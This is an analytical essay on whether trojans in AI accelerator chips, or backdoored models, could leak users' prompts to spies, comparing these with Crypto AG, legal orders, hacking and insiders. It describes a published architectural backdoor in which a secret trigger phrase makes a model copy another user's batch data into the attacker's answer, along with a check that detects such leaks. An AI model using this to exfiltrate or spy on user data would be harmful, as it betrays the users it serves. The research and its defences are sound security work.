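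A trojan that only copies text could operate with less information about the model, because the spy can work out the vocabulary later, but it would still have to find the token numbers. To choose between conversations, it would also need the tokens of a name or of a company's current instructions, or a pattern of activations to look for. The trojan described earlier that recognises a trigger word from activations works only because the attacker has also edited the model.

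All this information goes out of date. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, two DeepSeek models dominated at the start of the year, but newer ones such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 had become more prominent by the end. A chip might stay in service for years, but a list of tokens built into it for one model could be useless for the next. The spy would have to keep updating the trojan, and each update could be noticed.

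### Could another customer receive the stolen text?

A software attack suggests how stolen text might leave a data centre without a radio or any unusual connection. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that an altered model can pass one user's data to another customer whose request is in the same batch.

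The attacker changes the model's architecture, the series of operations it performs, and leaves the hardware alone. A few added operations check whether a prompt starts with a secret phrase. The attacker then sends a prompt starting with that phrase as an ordinary customer. The altered model copies data from another user's place in the batch to the attacker's, and the attacker receives the other user's answer. The victim gets the same answer as usual.

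This copying works every time the phrase activates it, but it captures only the answer. To capture the prompt too, the team made the model repeat it before answering. When they altered the most suitable layer, three small language models repeated the prompt in 88% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% without the change.

A spy can't choose whose requests share a batch with their own. If a provider runs 1,000 copies of a model and assigns requests at random, a spy's request has a one in 1,000 chance of landing in the same batch as a particular victim's. With 30 attempts, the chance is about 3%. Küchler and colleagues therefore consider attacks on chosen individuals difficult, but they warn that a spy could eavesdrop on whoever shares the batch.

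They also developed a check that can prove a model keeps users' data apart. It gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model. If an operation combines data from users 1 and 3, the result carries both labels. The check only has to store the lowest and highest label for each value, because these differ whenever data from more than one user has mixed. A model passes if every part of each user's output carries only that user's label.

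The team ran the check on 1,680 public model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. They proved that 361 were safe for the input sizes tested and found leaks in 269. The leaks were unintentional and came from a rounding method that sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so an extreme value in one user's data can slightly change everyone else's results. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit. The check was inconclusive for the remaining files, partly because it can't yet handle every type of operation or models whose data sizes vary.

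This check would not find a hardware trojan, because it examines the operations the model is supposed to perform and assumes the system carries them out correctly. A compromised chip could still mix its users' data while running a clean model that passes the check. Küchler and colleagues call for similar proofs at later stages, including when software translates the model into instructions for the hardware.

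Nobody appears to have built a chip-level version of the attack. In the software attack, the added operations have access to the whole batch in a known order. A trojan would have to work out which numbers belong to the spy and which to the victim as requests join and leave the batch. It would have to do this for a model its designer had never seen, perhaps with only a slice of each layer on the chip. It would also have to place the stolen data where the serving software would turn it into readable text in the spy's answer, without disrupting anyone else's.

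Even a working version would be useless on servers reserved for one customer, unless the spy also had an account there. The target is easiest to pick out on these servers, but no other customer is in the batch to receive the text.

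## What are prompts and answers worth to a spy?

In February 2026 OpenAI published the best evidence so far of how much an outsider can learn from one person's prompts. The company had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), this person mainly pasted in status reports for the model to polish. The reports covered what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against foreign governments and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

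The user only wanted help wording the reports, but they described the whole programme. According to one, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. The teams ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms and had over 100 tactics to choose from. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo called the effort "industrialized", as quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

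In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan had six parts, including sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents and stirring up anger over American tariffs. The model refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Despite the refusal, a spy reading this traffic would have had the plan about two weeks before the campaign's posts appeared.

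### What did OpenAI have to check elsewhere?

What a user types in a prompt may be false, so OpenAI searched the internet for evidence of what this user had described. One status report included a hashtag, "right-wing symbiont" in Japanese, which investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Another prompt described spreading a false obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023. The user also wrote that colleagues had impersonated dissidents on the social network Bluesky. OpenAI found five accounts there posing as one of these dissidents, all created on the same day.

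OpenAI couldn't confirm the staff numbers or most of what supposedly happened offline. The user wrote, for example, that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and that others had forged documents from a US county court.

Some of these figures were unflattering, which makes the rest somewhat easier to believe, since people who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. One update counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

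In another case from the same publication, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign of such activity on the ground, so a spy couldn't have told from the prompts whether they described an operation or a sales pitch. In a third case, scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims. Each entry gave a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. Anyone who stole these prompts would have learned about people other than the users who typed them.

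OpenAI could read one account's prompts together and in order, whereas a trojan on a shared chip might catch only a single report. One report would have been enough to expose the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI needed many to work out the size of the programme. Status reports are still unusually valuable to a spy, because each one condenses the work of hundreds of people into a few pages.

### What do governments type into AI?

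The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, opened an AI portal called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) announced it in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used it almost every day, according to a senior official in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Official counts differ, and a day later Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a higher figure.

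Much of the work is office work. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* gives two examples from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief: writing a job description, and loading all the papers for an annual report to Congress so the model can draft it. The second is much more useful to a spy, because the staff member has gathered the relevant documents in one place.

In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already had Gemini. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Classified work runs on other networks. Impact Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026),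 and Impact Level 7 is for highly restricted data. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to deploy AI at both levels.

The military was already using commercial models for classified work by then. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Anthropic's models had run in Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, until the Pentagon replaced them during a dispute with Anthropic. Prompts on these systems are probably worth far more to a foreign state than those on GenAI.mil. They are also harder to get out, because secret and top-secret work runs in clouds with no connection to outside networks.

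Officials also use public chatbots. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends federal networks against hackers. In summer 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to a Politico report cited by Senator Grassley (2026). TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the uploads set off security alerts and an internal review. CISA said Gottumukkala had a temporary exception to its block on the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). Grassley asked for a list of the files and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

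No public evidence suggests that a foreign government obtained those files. But the incident shows that some government secrets pass through the same chips as the general public's prompts, so a spy who watched only official government systems would miss them.

### How much data is 57 million prompts?

By 22 May 2026, GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The Pentagon hasn't published their length. If each had 500 tokens, a little under a page of text, the total would be

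57,000,000 × 500 × 17 bits = 485 billion bits, or about 61 gigabytes.

This is less than half the size of Llama 3.1 70B's weights. Spread over the 164 days since the launch, it averages about 34 kbit/s. The radio trojan described earlier sent about 25 kbit/s, so a channel of that speed could have carried nearly three-quarters of what 1.3 million people typed. No single chip handles all of this traffic, so the comparison is only about its size.

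The result depends heavily on the assumed length:

| Average prompt | Total for 57 million prompts | Average rate | Size relative to Llama 3.1 70B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 61 GB | 34 kbit/s | 0.43 times |
| 1,170 tokens | 141 GB | 80 kbit/s | Equal |
| 6,000 tokens | 727 GB | 410 kbit/s | 5 times |

The last row uses roughly the average length on OpenRouter, which is probably too high for military office workers. But 500 tokens may be too low if attachments are included. CDO Magazine also reports 6.9 million uploaded documents, which would add 73 gigabytes at 5,000 tokens each. Less of this text would reach the accelerator if the portal searched a user's documents and gave the model only the relevant passages, which it can do. There were also more than 870,000 sessions with AI agents. If each took in 100,000 tokens of new text, as a long programming session might, they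 would add 185 gigabytes, three times as much as the prompts.

One person's prompts amount to little data. The average user had sent 44 prompts in five months, or 47 kilobytes if each was 500 tokens long. A 1 kbit/s channel could send them all in about six minutes.

### Source code, deals and passwords

There is less public evidence about companies. Johnson recounts in *An Emerging Risk* that Samsung engineers pasted source code and internal notes into ChatGPT in 2023, and that the company responded by banning generative AI. There is no public sign that a competitor got the code.

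A competitor might not have much use for leaked code, because copying it is legally dangerous and a few files are hard to use without the rest of the program. Hackers would find it more valuable, because they can search it for security flaws. Sometimes the prompt will already describe a flaw, since a programmer who asks an AI to repair one usually has to explain it. The flaw can be exploited until every customer has installed the repair.

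Even smaller amounts of information about deals can be valuable. A bidder who learns a rival's maximum price can offer slightly more, and a trader who learns of a takeover can buy shares before the announcement. A price may be only five or six tokens long, though the thief also needs to know which deal it belongs to.

With legal advice, the answer can be worth more than the prompt. In the earlier example, the lawyer asks a chatbot for the weak points of a contract. The other side already has the contract, but it doesn't have the list of weak points in the chatbot's answer.

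Stolen passwords and access keys do the most damage for their size. An AI agent reads files, logs and emails as it works, and some of these contain the keys that let one program log in to another. A 40-character key might take 30 tokens, or about 500 bits, so a 1 kbit/s channel could send it in half a second. The thief could then log in to a database that had never passed through the chip and copy it over an ordinary internet connection, so the speed of the trojan's channel would no longer limit the theft. If the key belonged to an engineer at an AI company, it might even give the thief access to the model's weights.

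A stolen key also has weaknesses. The company can replace it, and some keys expire within hours. Using one leaves a record in the system it opens, and investigators might eventually use that record to trace the theft to the AI servers.

### Health, blackmail and recruitment

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone they know. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that AI companions are a security risk because a foreign government could blackmail users with the sexual fantasies, traumas and nude photographs they share. It suggests that these companions might especially attract people with security clearances, who can't discuss their work with friends or family. The argument is plausible, but the piece gives no case of a spy blackmailing someone this way.

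Stolen prompts may be more realistically used to recruit informants than to blackmail people. Intelligence officers look for people with access to secrets and a reason to sell them, such as debts or a grievance against an employer. Prompts can reveal such a reason, for example when someone asks a chatbot how to hide gambling losses from a spouse. OpenAI banned accounts, probably based in China, that were used to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting company. People who write such emails would benefit from knowing which officials needed money.

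The danger is more direct for dissidents. The user in OpenAI's main case described the arrest of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also wrote that officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and that officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Police who work this way could use a stolen conversation about politics or depression once they knew whose it was.

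A spy who got text from a trojan in a shared accelerator often wouldn't know who wrote it. Someone describing symptoms has no reason to type their own name, although a pasted hospital letter would include it. Most people also have no access that a foreign state wants. The most likely buyer for their secrets would be a criminal, who would need to find something valuable enough to justify the effort of identifying them.

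### How does this compare with stealing the weights?

The user in the Chinese police operation reported that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. These free models were good enough that the teams could do much of their work without stealing a leading American model. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted to know about the operation had no free substitute for the user's status reports.

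This difference doesn't hold for all user data. A trader can sometimes guess at a takeover from public filings, and most homework questions have thousands of near-copies. Free models also aren't always good enough. A state that wants the best available system for hacking or weapons research may have no substitute for the weights of a leading model.

Weights lose value as better models appear, and news of a merger loses value as soon as the companies announce it. Other user data stays useful much longer. A password works until someone changes it, and a blackmailer can use an HIV diagnosis against a person for life. Old text can also help explain new text. The false obituary that OpenAI's user described dated from 2023, and investigators used it two years later to help judge whether the user's other claims were true.

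Few thieves can make full use of a leading model's weights, because running the model for many users takes many accelerators and skilled engineers. Using a stolen prompt only requires reading it. But each prompt is useful to fewer people. A prompt might contain a bid price that matters to one rival, or a confession that one blackmailer could use, while any AI company or government with enough computing power could use stolen weights.

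User data stands out for the harm it can do per bit. Suppose, in round numbers, that a leading model's weights fill one terabyte and are worth $1 billion to a thief. Each bit is then worth about a hundredth of a cent, and a 500-token prompt has the same value per bit if it is worth about a dollar. Most prompts are worth nothing to a spy, but a single one worth $1 million would bring the average for a million prompts up to a dollar. The recovery phrases that the Ledger implants stole are an extreme case of high value per bit, since each held only 264 bits.

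A thief can also use stolen prompts sooner than stolen weights. If the operator stops a leak halfway through, every prompt leaked by then is still useful, unlike half a set of weights. At 1 kbit/s, a month of leaking would yield either about 300,000 prompts of 500 tokens each or less than 0.25% of the weights of Llama 3.1 70B.

Few individual conversations could do as much total harm as a complete copy of the model's weights. Someone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it against anyone, for as long as it remains useful.

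### Would a spy drown in trivia?

The vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's government work cited in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One objection is that a spy who stole millions of prompts about such work would learn very little.

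Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, thinks routine prompts are valuable in bulk because together they form a "cognitive fingerprint" that shows how American officers reason about problems such as escalation and supply. He imagines a student who asks for an essay on how China would respond to a resupply exercise at a disputed reef in the South China Sea. He argues that the student's follow-up questions would show more of their thinking than the original request.

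This is commentary, and Johnson cites no case of anyone building such a picture from prompts. A student's essay question also reflects the syllabus more than American plans. His argument is stronger for logistics. If many people suddenly ask for help with fuel contracts or travel forms for one port, a foreign state might learn of a deployment even though each prompt is unremarkable.

A few valuable prompts may be enough for a thief. If one in 10,000 of the 57 million prompts is worth reading, there are 5,700 worth reading in total. A 1 kbit/s channel could carry about 3% of all the prompts, and a random 3% would include about 170 of the valuable ones.

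The missing names are a more serious problem, but OpenAI's investigation shows one way around it. The hashtag was so rare that investigators could connect the user's report with particular posts. Another prompt mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", words that also appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Chinese propaganda in 2024. A spy could search for a project name or an odd phrase in the same way. This works for organisations, which leave traces of their work elsewhere, but does little to identify a person who has mentioned only a headache and an unhappy marriage.

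The volume of prompts need not overwhelm a spy's analysts, because an AI model can now do the first reading. At a minute and a half per prompt, nearly 800 analysts would need a year to read all 57 million. An AI model would have to process 28.5 billion tokens, which one server with eight GPUs could do in just over six days at the speed of the LMSYS prefill servers described earlier.

So few prompts are valuable that even a small error rate in AI sorting produces many false alarms. If the model finds 90% of the 5,700 valuable prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 5,100 real finds and 570,000 false alarms. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 4,600 real finds and 5,700 false alarms, which one analyst could read in about six and a half weeks. This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but in practice it would repeat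 some, leaving the analyst more to read.

A slow trojan, though, can't leak most of the text that passes through the hardware. A 1 kbit/s channel delivers about 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens a day, which the server from the LMSYS example could process in under two minutes. The trojan has to select what to send before any of this sorting can happen, and it can't run a large language model to do so.

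Even if reading stolen prompts costs little, it doesn't show the spy which ones are true. OpenAI's investigators had the user's prompts in plain text and still had to search social networks, old news reports and the creation dates of fake accounts to confirm a few claims. A foreign intelligence service would have to do the same work for every stolen prompt it wanted to act on.

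## Would a state use a chip trojan, or get the same data another way?

From 1970 to 2018 the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to other governments, at first in partnership with West Germany. This is the best-documented case of a state reading foreign secrets through equipment its targets had bought. It makes a trojan in an AI chip more plausible, but a modern intelligence service has several simpler ways to get people's prompts.

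### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, opened Crypto AG in 1952. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history that draws on leaked CIA and German documents, describes his earlier talks with the American codebreaker William Friedman about which countries should get his best cipher machines. In 1960 Hagelin signed an agreement with the CIA that barred sales to certain countries. He received $600,000 for the lost business and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

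West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and passed half of it to the CIA eight days later. A Liechtenstein law firm provided the apparent owner but didn't know that the BND was behind the purchase. The Germans sold their half to the CIA in 1994.

Crypto AG's electronic machines scrambled each message with a long stream of seemingly random bits generated from a secret key. The bits came from shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step while a formula fills the empty place at the end. Peter Jenks, of the US National Security Agency (NSA), found a way to make the output look random to customers, while anyone who knew the weakness and had enough computing power could still break the encryption. The NSA then designed the encryption, and Crypto AG built it into its products.

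A 1998 magazine article claimed that the machines sent the secret key with each message. Crypto Museum says this was true of only one product, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the synchronising signal at the start of a transmission. The radio trojan described earlier hides stolen weights in much the same place.

Crypto AG sold to more than sixty countries, according to the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. Crypto Museum's list of targets includes Iran, Egypt, Argentina, Indonesia and the Vatican. All NATO members were originally supposed to get strong machines, but the NSA gradually took Spain, Greece, Italy and Türkiye off the list. By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted. Without the operation, it could have read an estimated 29% at most. In 1988 the operation yielded 19,000 decrypted messages from Iran, at least 80% of the country's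 total.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) investigated after journalists exposed the operation in February 2020. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the delegation confirmed from Swiss intelligence files that foreign services had owned Crypto AG and that the company had exported weak machines, so these facts don't depend on the leaked CIA history alone. The delegation had no doubt that the history was authentic, but found errors in its account of Switzerland.

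### Why did customers keep buying?

Customers and employees noticed the weaknesses many times. In 1979 the Argentine navy found one and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires, where he offered a repair that the NSA had designed. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina discovered that Britain and the United States had broken its codes. The company's mathematician, who was in on the secret, blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were safe. Argentina accepted this and kept buying them.

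Crypto AG's head of research, Peter Frutiger, replaced the weak encryption in a Syrian machine, and the NSA could no longer read its messages. The chief executive fired him in 1977, although Frutiger later said he had left by choice. In 1992 Iran arrested the salesman Hans Bühler and held him for months. Once released, he told the press that Crypto AG's machines contained backdoors. The Swiss police investigated, but closed the case in 1995 without establishing who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned it, but according to GPDel, the service told the police it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto AG.

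This history could somewhat reassure a state, because the operation survived years of well-founded suspicion. But the leaked history may make the operation look easier than it was, since the CIA repeatedly had to replace weak designs as customers and engineers found them. Fixing one popular machine meant soldering in three new memory chips. Nobody can replace a circuit inside an accelerator that way, so a state whose trojan was discovered would probably have to abandon it.

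A trojan would also need its own way to send data out, because prompts and activations inside an accelerator don't normally go where a foreign service can pick them up. Crypto AG's customers transmitted their own encrypted messages, often by radio, and the NSA intercepted them without adding anything to the traffic. Selection wasn't a problem either, because governments used Crypto AG's encryption machines for messages they considered worth protecting.

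Other countries could also exploit the weak machines. The Dutch navy shared its method of breaking them with Britain during the Falklands War, and Switzerland later used the weaknesses for its own spying. An AI trojan would carry the same risk if its output were easy to read once someone found it, and some of the victims might be citizens of the state that planted it.

### The African Union headquarters

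China paid for the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and built its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the network had been sending the organisation's data to Shanghai for five years. According to the Mail & Guardian, technicians noticed in January 2017 that data use peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was almost empty.

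The report relied on anonymous African Union sources. China's ambassador to the organisation called it "preposterous and absurd" (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018). The head of the African Union's commission also rejected it during a visit to Beijing, saying the organisation had no secret dossiers and nothing to spy on (Africanews, 2018). No technical study of the servers or their traffic appears to be public.

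Le Monde's sources also said that the organisation had replaced its servers and that a search had found microphones in desks and walls. Morocco World News (2018) adds that the organisation declined a Chinese offer to configure the new servers. Officials would have had little reason to take these steps if they had found nothing, but the main accounts of them come from the same newspaper investigation. Le Monde also cited documents showing that American and British agencies had spied on the building, so choosing a different supplier would not have kept out every foreign service.

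The alleged operation resembles a chip trojan because the supplier had access before the customer moved in, but it didn't need altered chips. Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter* describes an undocumented entry point that gave Chinese administrators access to the whole system, and the data then went out over the internet.

Copying whole servers is also easier to notice than copying selected text. In the two hours of the reported peak, a 1 kbit/s channel would carry only 900 kilobytes, but that would be enough for more than 400 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

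### Who has access to AI chips before the customer does?

Most leading accelerators depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The last row of the table shows a largely separate Chinese supply chain.

| Part of the supply chain | Examples of companies | States with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
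| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States and countries with plants |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States and countries with factories |
| Chinese accelerators | Huawei, SMIC | China |

Even a state with influence over a company can't freely alter the company's products. A trojan in an Nvidia design would have to get past engineers who check each other's work, and if the state ordered Nvidia to include one, more people would know about it. Taiwan and South Korea could in principle pressure their manufacturers, but their economies rely on foreign customers trusting those manufacturers. A foreign intelligence service could instead recruit an engineer at one of these companies without the company's home government knowing.

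China has little control over Nvidia's designs or TSMC's main factories, so its best opportunities to tamper with Western accelerators are probably in boards, smaller components, assembly and distribution. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips are already entering global distribution channels. Someone who can pass off a counterfeit as genuine might also be able to deliver an altered part, though counterfeiters usually want money.

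### Did the H20 have a backdoor?

Nvidia made the H20 accelerator for China, reducing its performance to satisfy American export rules. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The regulator was worried that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* traces those calls to a bill from May 2025. The regulator cited China's laws on data security and personal information, but did not claim that the H20 copied anyone's prompts.

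Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, so the meeting was not a finding against the company. The regulator appears to have published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia's denial doesn't rule out a trojan, because the company could be unaware of one that someone else had planted.

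The American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smuggling to China. One proposed method is for a trusted server to send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

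from the server. Such a check reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about what it is computing. It does, however, create a regular message from the chip to the outside. Even if a trojan could use every bit of a 64-byte reply, it would have room for only 30 tokens, or 720 a day with one reply an hour. That would be useless for most conversations but enough for passwords.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing,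 and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. This supports the claim that Nvidia can locate chips whose owners want it to, but it is not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker in July 2025.

The bill gained momentum in November 2026 after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang resigned. Lawmakers and advocates said that Congress had become more likely to restrict China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access To AI Chips* (2026). Congress was considering three chip measures for the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act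 and the AI OVERWATCH Act. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July. In early December, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

If Congress requires location checks, foreign customers will have to trust that the new feature does only what the law describes. China's regulator could then cite a real mechanism, but would still need evidence that anyone was using it to steal data.

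### Are Chinese accelerators any different?

Western governments have a similar worry about Chinese hardware. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and Huawei designs accelerators and builds the servers around them. A foreign ministry that bought a complete Huawei system would be trusting a single supplier, subject to that law, with nearly everything that handles its prompts.

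No one has publicly confirmed a data-stealing trojan in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American law because Huawei had probably developed them with restricted American technology. People sometimes mistake this warning about export controls for evidence of spying.

Britain spent years examining Huawei's telecommunications equipment at a special centre. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the software, but said that Britain's cyber security agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This is mildly reassuring about those products, but an intelligence service could exploit an accidental defect just as well as a deliberate one, so an inspection like this may do little to show whether equipment is safe from spying.

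American law already restricts some Chinese chips without proof of a trojan. Starting in December 2027, a provision of the defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Worrying about memory chips is sensible, since they hold users' data as well as the model's weights.

GPDel drew an even stricter conclusion from the Crypto AG case, saying that it would be irresponsible for the Swiss government to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Switzerland had been able to check its own Crypto AG machines, and even influence their design, because the company developed them there. Hardly any countries can make competitive AI accelerators, so most could not follow GPDel's advice for AI chips and have to choose which foreign state to trust.

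### Are there easier ways to get the same prompts?

A state can often order the provider to hand over the text. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies have obtained foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Courts can order large disclosures even in ordinary lawsuits. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. If each conversation had 1,000 tokens, a trojan leaking 1 kbit/s would need almost 11 years to send them all.

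Legal orders work only on companies within the state's reach and on text that the provider keeps or can be made to collect. The provider's lawyers also learn what the agency wants, although a secrecy order may stop them from telling anyone else.

A state with no legal power over the provider can try to hack it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. Most providers are better protected than that, but a successful intruder could get stored conversations in order and with account details attached, which would be hard to do with a trojan in an accelerator.

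Hacking the user's computer is often the best way to spy on one chosen person, though it is slower for a whole population. The computer has the user's prompts before they are encrypted, along with files the user never gave the chatbot. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that browser extensions with about 8 million users were collecting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The collectors appear to have wanted to sell the data, but a spy could use the same method.

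Recruiting an insider can be cheap. In 2022, an American court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which had paid him about $300,000 and given him a luxury watch. Prosecutors said that another employee had looked up data on thousands of accounts. An engineer at an AI company might have similar access to users' conversations, though companies can limit who sees them and log each search.

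A state could watch network traffic without access to the provider or the user's computer, but Whisper Leak could only recognise topics this way, so the method would not replace stealing the prompts themselves.

The table gives rough judgements for a large chatbot service that keeps its users' conversations.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Risk of exposure | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
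| Legal order | Low | Days to months | Stored text, often with names | Low to moderate | Poor, but the state may not need it |
| Hacking the provider | Moderate | Weeks to years | Potentially very broad | Moderate | Fairly good |
| Hacking the user | Low to moderate | Days to months | One person, or one popular program | Moderate | Fairly good |
| Insider | Low to moderate | Months to years | Whatever the person can open | Moderate to high | Poor if the person confesses |
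| Network traffic | Low for a state with access | Immediate | Mostly topics and times | Low | Good |
| Chip trojan | Very high | Years | Broad access, but little text and few names | Low at first, then permanent | Uncertain |

The delay is a strong reason not to use a trojan, because an accelerator takes years to go from early design to wide use. A spy who wants to know about next month's negotiations can't wait that long. The risk of exposure also lasts longer, because hackers can delete their tools, but a trojan added at the design stage stays in every chip sold, where a researcher might find it ten years later.

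How deniable a chip trojan is depends on who inserted it. Chip designers could say a strange circuit was a mistake or left over from testing, and a foundry could blame the designer. But only a few organisations can alter an advanced accelerator, so investigators would start with far fewer suspects than after most hacks.

### When could a trojan still be the better choice?

A trojan looks most useful against a government that runs its own AI on foreign chips. Suppose a ministry downloads an open model and installs it on imported accelerators in its own building. No outside provider has the conversations, so the exporting state can't obtain them with a legal order or by hacking a chatbot company. The public weights would also let the exporting state turn stolen activations into text.

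American intelligence would have had such a motive with the H20, because Chinese companies could use it to serve Chinese users beyond the reach of American courts. China would have the same motive wherever foreign governments run open models on Huawei's accelerators. The two governments' suspicions are therefore reasonable, but this doesn't show that either state acted on its motive.

A spy could instead attack the computers on the ministry's employees' desks or steal its network administrators' passwords. A trojan makes sense only if those are harder to attack than the chips, or if the spy wants a second source in case the ministry discovers the first. It might also appeal to a state that already controls the supplier, because adding one would cost it less.

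Isolated government networks contain some of the most valuable prompts, and their operators try hardest to keep hackers out. A chip trojan is attractive because hackers can't reach these networks over the internet, whereas the operator installs the chip. But without an internet connection, the trojan has nowhere to send the text.

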